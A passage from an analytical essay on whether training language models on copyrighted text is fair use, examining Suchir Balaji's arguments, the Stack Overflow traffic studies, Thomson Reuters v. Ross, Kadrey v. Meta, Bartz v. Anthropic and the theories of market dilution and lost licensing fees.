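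Balaji's use of low entropy as a sign of borrowing has a related flaw. A model asked to complete "The capital of France is" will choose "Paris" almost every time, so the entropy is close to zero and the estimated RMI is close to 100%. The answer is predictable because the fact leaves no room for the creative choices that copyright protects. A model that has memorised the opening of *Coriolanus* will also produce it with almost no entropy, although Shakespeare could have written it in many other ways. Low entropy therefore cannot distinguish a common fact from copied creative work. Balaji remarked that ChatGPT's jokes were plainly memorised because they were nearly deterministic. He may have been right, but a joke that thousands of websites repeat may have no identifiable owner.

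Balaji had good reason to want something better than a search for matching words. Close paraphrase can infringe copyright, as can copying a novel's plot and characters in detail, and OpenAI's searches for verbatim passages would miss much of that. A more useful test would be to train one model with a particular work and another without it, then compare their outputs. This would show how much the model depended on that work, though it would be very expensive for a system the size of ChatGPT. Someone would still have to compare the outputs with the original and decide whether the resemblance was in the author's expression or in the facts.

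## Commentators who found the market-substitution argument persuasive

Balaji's claims about market harm received more support than his information-theory argument. The people who publicly backed those claims were not lawyers, and no copyright lawyer is known to have endorsed his essay. Legal support for his position comes from court rulings, a government report and briefs about AI training in general.

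In *Suchir Balaji asks*, the business writer Josh Bernoff went through the essay factor by factor. He accepted the Stack Overflow figures as part of "pretty good evidence" that AI is undermining the market for copyrighted content. He also asked ChatGPT how Josh Bernoff explains that the passive voice makes writing ineffective, and it replied with a short paragraph about hidden subjects and vague sentences. He wrote that people could now get his opinion secondhand without reading his book or blog.

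Bernoff's example is better than the floating-point puzzle in one way, because the answer conveyed one identifiable author's views, while thousands of people could explain the rounding error. But it has the same legal weakness, because copyright does not protect an opinion about the passive voice, and a book reviewer could have summarised Bernoff's in much the same words.

Bernoff did not find the case "quite so clear-cut" as Balaji did. He had ChatGPT turn Donald Trump's position on tariffs into a sonnet, and accepted that this transformed the sources. He still expected AI companies to have great difficulty claiming fair use, partly because some of what their models generate is "just full copies". Balaji had written that outputs are almost never copies, so Bernoff reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning.

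In *Generative AI's Continuing Copyright Problems, an Essay in Memory of Suchir Balaji*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) wrote that Balaji "was right to consider" these copyright problems. The two had spoken by video call a few weeks before Balaji died. Marcus's evidence came from work with the artist Reid Southen, in which they asked image generators for an "Italian plumber" and got Nintendo's character Mario, showing that a model can output protected expression. Balaji meant his argument to hold even when a model doesn't do this, so Marcus was supporting a narrower claim that is easier to prove in court.

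Ed Newton-Rex had made the competition argument almost a year before Balaji. Newton-Rex, a composer, led the audio team at Stability AI until November 2023, when he resigned because he disagreed with the company's view that training on copyrighted works is fair use. In his resignation statement he quoted factor 4 and wrote that generative models can clearly be used to create works that compete with those they were trained on. He was thinking of new songs competing with existing ones, which is a different kind of competition from an answer that saves someone a visit to a website. He later founded Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that license their data, so he now has a professional interest in the question.

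### The evidence from Stack Overflow

Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen wrote the study that Balaji relied on, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024). To estimate how many people would have visited Stack Overflow without ChatGPT, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other popular websites whose combined traffic had followed Stack Overflow's before November 2022. Afterwards, Stack Overflow's traffic fell below the control by about a million visitors a day, which is the 12% that Balaji cited.

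The drop in new questions was steepest on topics that ChatGPT handles well, which makes a general slump in the technology industry a less likely explanation. The researchers attributed Reddit's resilience to social ties among members of its developer forums. If a chatbot had learned from both sites, copying alone could not explain why only one declined.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs found a larger effect on posting in a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus*. They compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites within six months. Burtch and his colleagues had found the decline concentrated among newer users, but del Rio-Chanona's team found that experienced users were posting less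 too. The quality of the remaining posts did not change noticeably, so ChatGPT was probably replacing good questions as well as trivial ones.

Research on Wikipedia comes closer to testing whether overlap with a chatbot matters. In 2025 Lyu and colleagues sorted articles by their similarity to what ChatGPT could write on the same subject. Among newly created, popular articles, the similar ones lost more views and edits after ChatGPT's release than the dissimilar ones.

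None of these studies separates the effect of copying from the effect of competition by a useful product. Let V₀ be the visits a site would get without ChatGPT, V₁ its visits with ChatGPT as it exists, and V₂ its visits if OpenAI had built ChatGPT without copying the site. Then

V₀ − V₁ = (V₀ − V₂) + (V₂ − V₁)

The Stack Overflow researchers estimated the total loss, V₀ − V₁. It is the sum of V₀ − V₂, the loss to competition that would have happened even without copying from the site, and V₂ − V₁, the loss due to copying. Suppose a site had 100 visits before ChatGPT (V₀) and 88 after (V₁). If a version of ChatGPT trained only on manuals and other websites would have left the site with 91 visits (V₂), copying accounts for 3 of the 12 lost visits.

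The result depends on how much material is left out. A model trained without a single site might perform about the same, because the same explanations appear elsewhere, but it could become much worse at answering programmers' questions if every unlicensed explanation of programming were removed.

The programmers who write Stack Overflow's answers own the copyright in them and release them under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse the text with credit. The company loses advertising revenue when traffic falls, but the contributors were never paid for visits. Factor 4 concerns the market for the copyrighted work, so even a proven fall in traffic would not easily show harm to the people who own the answers.

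### Direct substitution in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Copyright owners now usually argue three kinds of market harm. In a joint amicus brief with the Writers Guild of America West and others, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity listed them as direct substitution, damage to licensing markets, and market dilution, the theory that a flood of AI-generated works can harm existing ones. Balaji argued direct substitution and lost licence fees, but not dilution.

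The direct-substitution argument has succeeded in one appeal about AI training. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. Ross's contractors used thousands of these headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a question with good and bad answers taken from court opinions, and the search engine learned from the memos which passages answer a question well.

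Judge Stephanos Bibas at first wanted a jury to decide whether Ross Intelligence's use of Thomson Reuters' headnotes was fair, but in February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 of them, as Sag recounted in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). Ross appealed. At the hearing, its lawyers conceded that "at some level" the two companies' products were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

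The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross had aspired to be a direct competitor and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Markus Brinsa (2026) explained in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court found the use "minimally transformative, at best" and found that factor 4 favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute.

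Ross's search engine never showed customers the headnotes, only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. Balaji had likewise argued that a product can substitute for its training material without reproducing it, and the ruling gives that idea some appellate support. The ruling also weakens the argument that copying cannot cause relevant harm if the public never reads the copies.

There are good reasons not to apply the result directly to ChatGPT. Ross's software could not generate text, and the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Before the hearing, Kyle Jahner noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) that Ross competed more directly with the copied source than OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic do. Ross could also have written its own questions from ten million free court opinions, so it had less reason to copy than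 a developer that needs a wide range of ordinary prose.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* reaches. Kevin Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) treated it as a warning to companies like OpenAI. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expect litigants in other AI cases to test the decision's reasoning almost immediately. The decision does not bind Judge Stein in New York.

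Authors suing over language models have had less success arguing direct substitution. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on 23 June 2025, the plaintiffs did not claim that the chatbot Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, an expert could not get Meta's Llama models to output more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Neither judge had evidence that readers were using a chatbot instead of buying a particular plaintiff's book.

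### Market dilution

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey*. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the thirteen authors had to win decisively on market harm. They had barely argued market dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it. Chhabria nevertheless called dilution authors' most promising argument, and thought that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win.

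He reasoned that a model trained on novels lets one person produce enormous numbers of competing novels with little time or effort. Buyers have limited money and attention, so some of those books will sell in place of human ones even if none copies a protected sentence. He expected the effect to vary, with Agatha Christie's sales probably surviving, while a flood of machine-written mysteries might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Because the authors lost, this part of his opinion did not decide the case and binds no other court.

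Judge William Alsup had dismissed the same concern in *Bartz*, comparing it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria replied that a child taught to write cannot turn out countless books on demand. Barbara Bruni (2026), in *Training on Trial*, argues that AI training unsettles the traditional relationship between transformative use and market substitution. Usually, the more someone changes a work, the less the result competes with it, but a language model can change thousands of novels beyond recognition and still be used to write novels that compete with them.

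The US Copyright Office had endorsed dilution a month earlier, in a pre-publication report on AI training dated 9 May 2025. The Office acknowledged that it was entering "uncharted territory" but read the statute's reference to effects on the potential market as broad enough to include this harm. It gave the example of thousands of AI-generated romance novels reducing sales of the human-written ones used in training. The report is advisory, and Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* called the report rushed and said it bungled the fair-use analysis.

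Sag told Judge Stein that individual rights are "a poor fit" for such speculative, collective harms. A copyright owner sues over copying of her own work, but a flood of romance novels would hurt every romance writer, even those whose books no developer had copied. Removing any one author's books from the training data would hardly reduce the flood. His brief also cites a 2026 study by Zheng Dai and David Gifford, who found that the outputs of one common type of image generator often cannot be traced to particular training works.

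Supporters of the dilution theory have a partial answer in factor 4, under which courts already consider the effect of widespread copying. Chhabria therefore compared a world in which developers may copy authors' books with one in which they may not. But courts have traditionally asked what would happen if many people copied the *same* work. Dilution arises when a few companies each copy millions of different works, and there is no established rule for how much of the resulting harm any one author can claim.

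A more basic objection follows from Lee's *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, which treats a model's ability to generate new, non-infringing works as serving a fair-use purpose. If he is right, courts that accept the dilution theory would be counting the creation of new works as harm, even though copyright is supposed to encourage it. The Justice Department rejected that theory on similar grounds. The objection has less force if most of the new works are hasty imitations, but judges are generally reluctant to rule on the merit of books.

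Balaji's programming example involves neither a flood of new works nor copied wording. A court that limits direct substitution to protected expression could count the lost visit only under a broader theory of indirect harm. Sag allows for such a theory in appropriate circumstances and calls it "indirect expressive substitution", but the requirement that the substitution be expressive would still be a problem for an answer about arithmetic.

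### Lost licensing fees

The judges in the two cases on language models rejected Balaji's argument about licences. Chhabria, like OpenAI, called it circular because it assumes authors were entitled to a fee. Counting every missing fee as harm would defeat almost any fair-use defence, since a copyright owner can always say she would have accepted payment. Alsup agreed that a market for training licences might develop but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it.

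Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*. Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, presented the sum as a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. The sum is a poor guide to the price of a training licence, because Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use and Anthropic's legal exposure came from the pirated books it had downloaded and kept.

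An older precedent also supports copyright owners. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), Texaco scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. Publishers had set up a clearing house that sold permission to make such copies, and the Second Circuit counted the lost fees as market harm. To avoid circular reasoning, the court considered only "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". A publisher therefore has to show that a market for permissions exists or is likely to develop, and cannot simply name a price after someone has copied its work.

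The Copyright Alliance (2026) cites *Texaco* in its brief to Judge Stein and argues that robust markets for AI training already exist. It lists several agreements, including those between The New York Times and Amazon, Axel Springer and OpenAI, Universal Music and Stability AI, and Getty Images and Perplexity. The list mixes different kinds of deal. Perplexity, for instance, pays Getty to display its pictures in search results. Sag argues that licences bought for access to material or to avoid a lawsuit do not establish a broader market for training. He also considers internet-scale licensing impossible. News archives and music catalogues have owners who can negotiate, but a developer could hardly track down everyone who has answered a question on a forum.

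The Copyright Office took a middle position. It thought unlicensed training should fare worse under factor 4 where a licensing market exists or is feasible, and better where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable. This approach would help the Times more than it would help most bloggers.

In *Ross*, the Third Circuit appears to have been more receptive than the California judges. According to Mills, it found that the market for headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing" and noted that Thomson Reuters was using them to train its own AI products. The lack of sales to outsiders did not prove that there was no market. Mills goes too far in summarising the decision as a rule that training is unfair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, because the court also found that Ross copied for nearly the same purpose as Westlaw, to replace it.

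That finding about purpose resolves the circularity. In *Texaco* the copying was not transformative, so the court could treat the lost fees as owed to the publishers. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher reproduced small versions of Grateful Dead posters in an illustrated history of the band. The Second Circuit held the use transformative and refused to count the lost licence fee, even though the publisher had paid other owners for similar images. Sag relies on that case to argue that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. Charlesworth's account of training supports the opposite conclusion, because she thinks developers copy good writing to exploit its expressive value. If so, a training fee would be an ordinary payment for using the work. Judge Stein has to follow both Second Circuit precedents, so the licensing deals Balaji cited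 will count for little unless the judge first agrees with him about factor 1.
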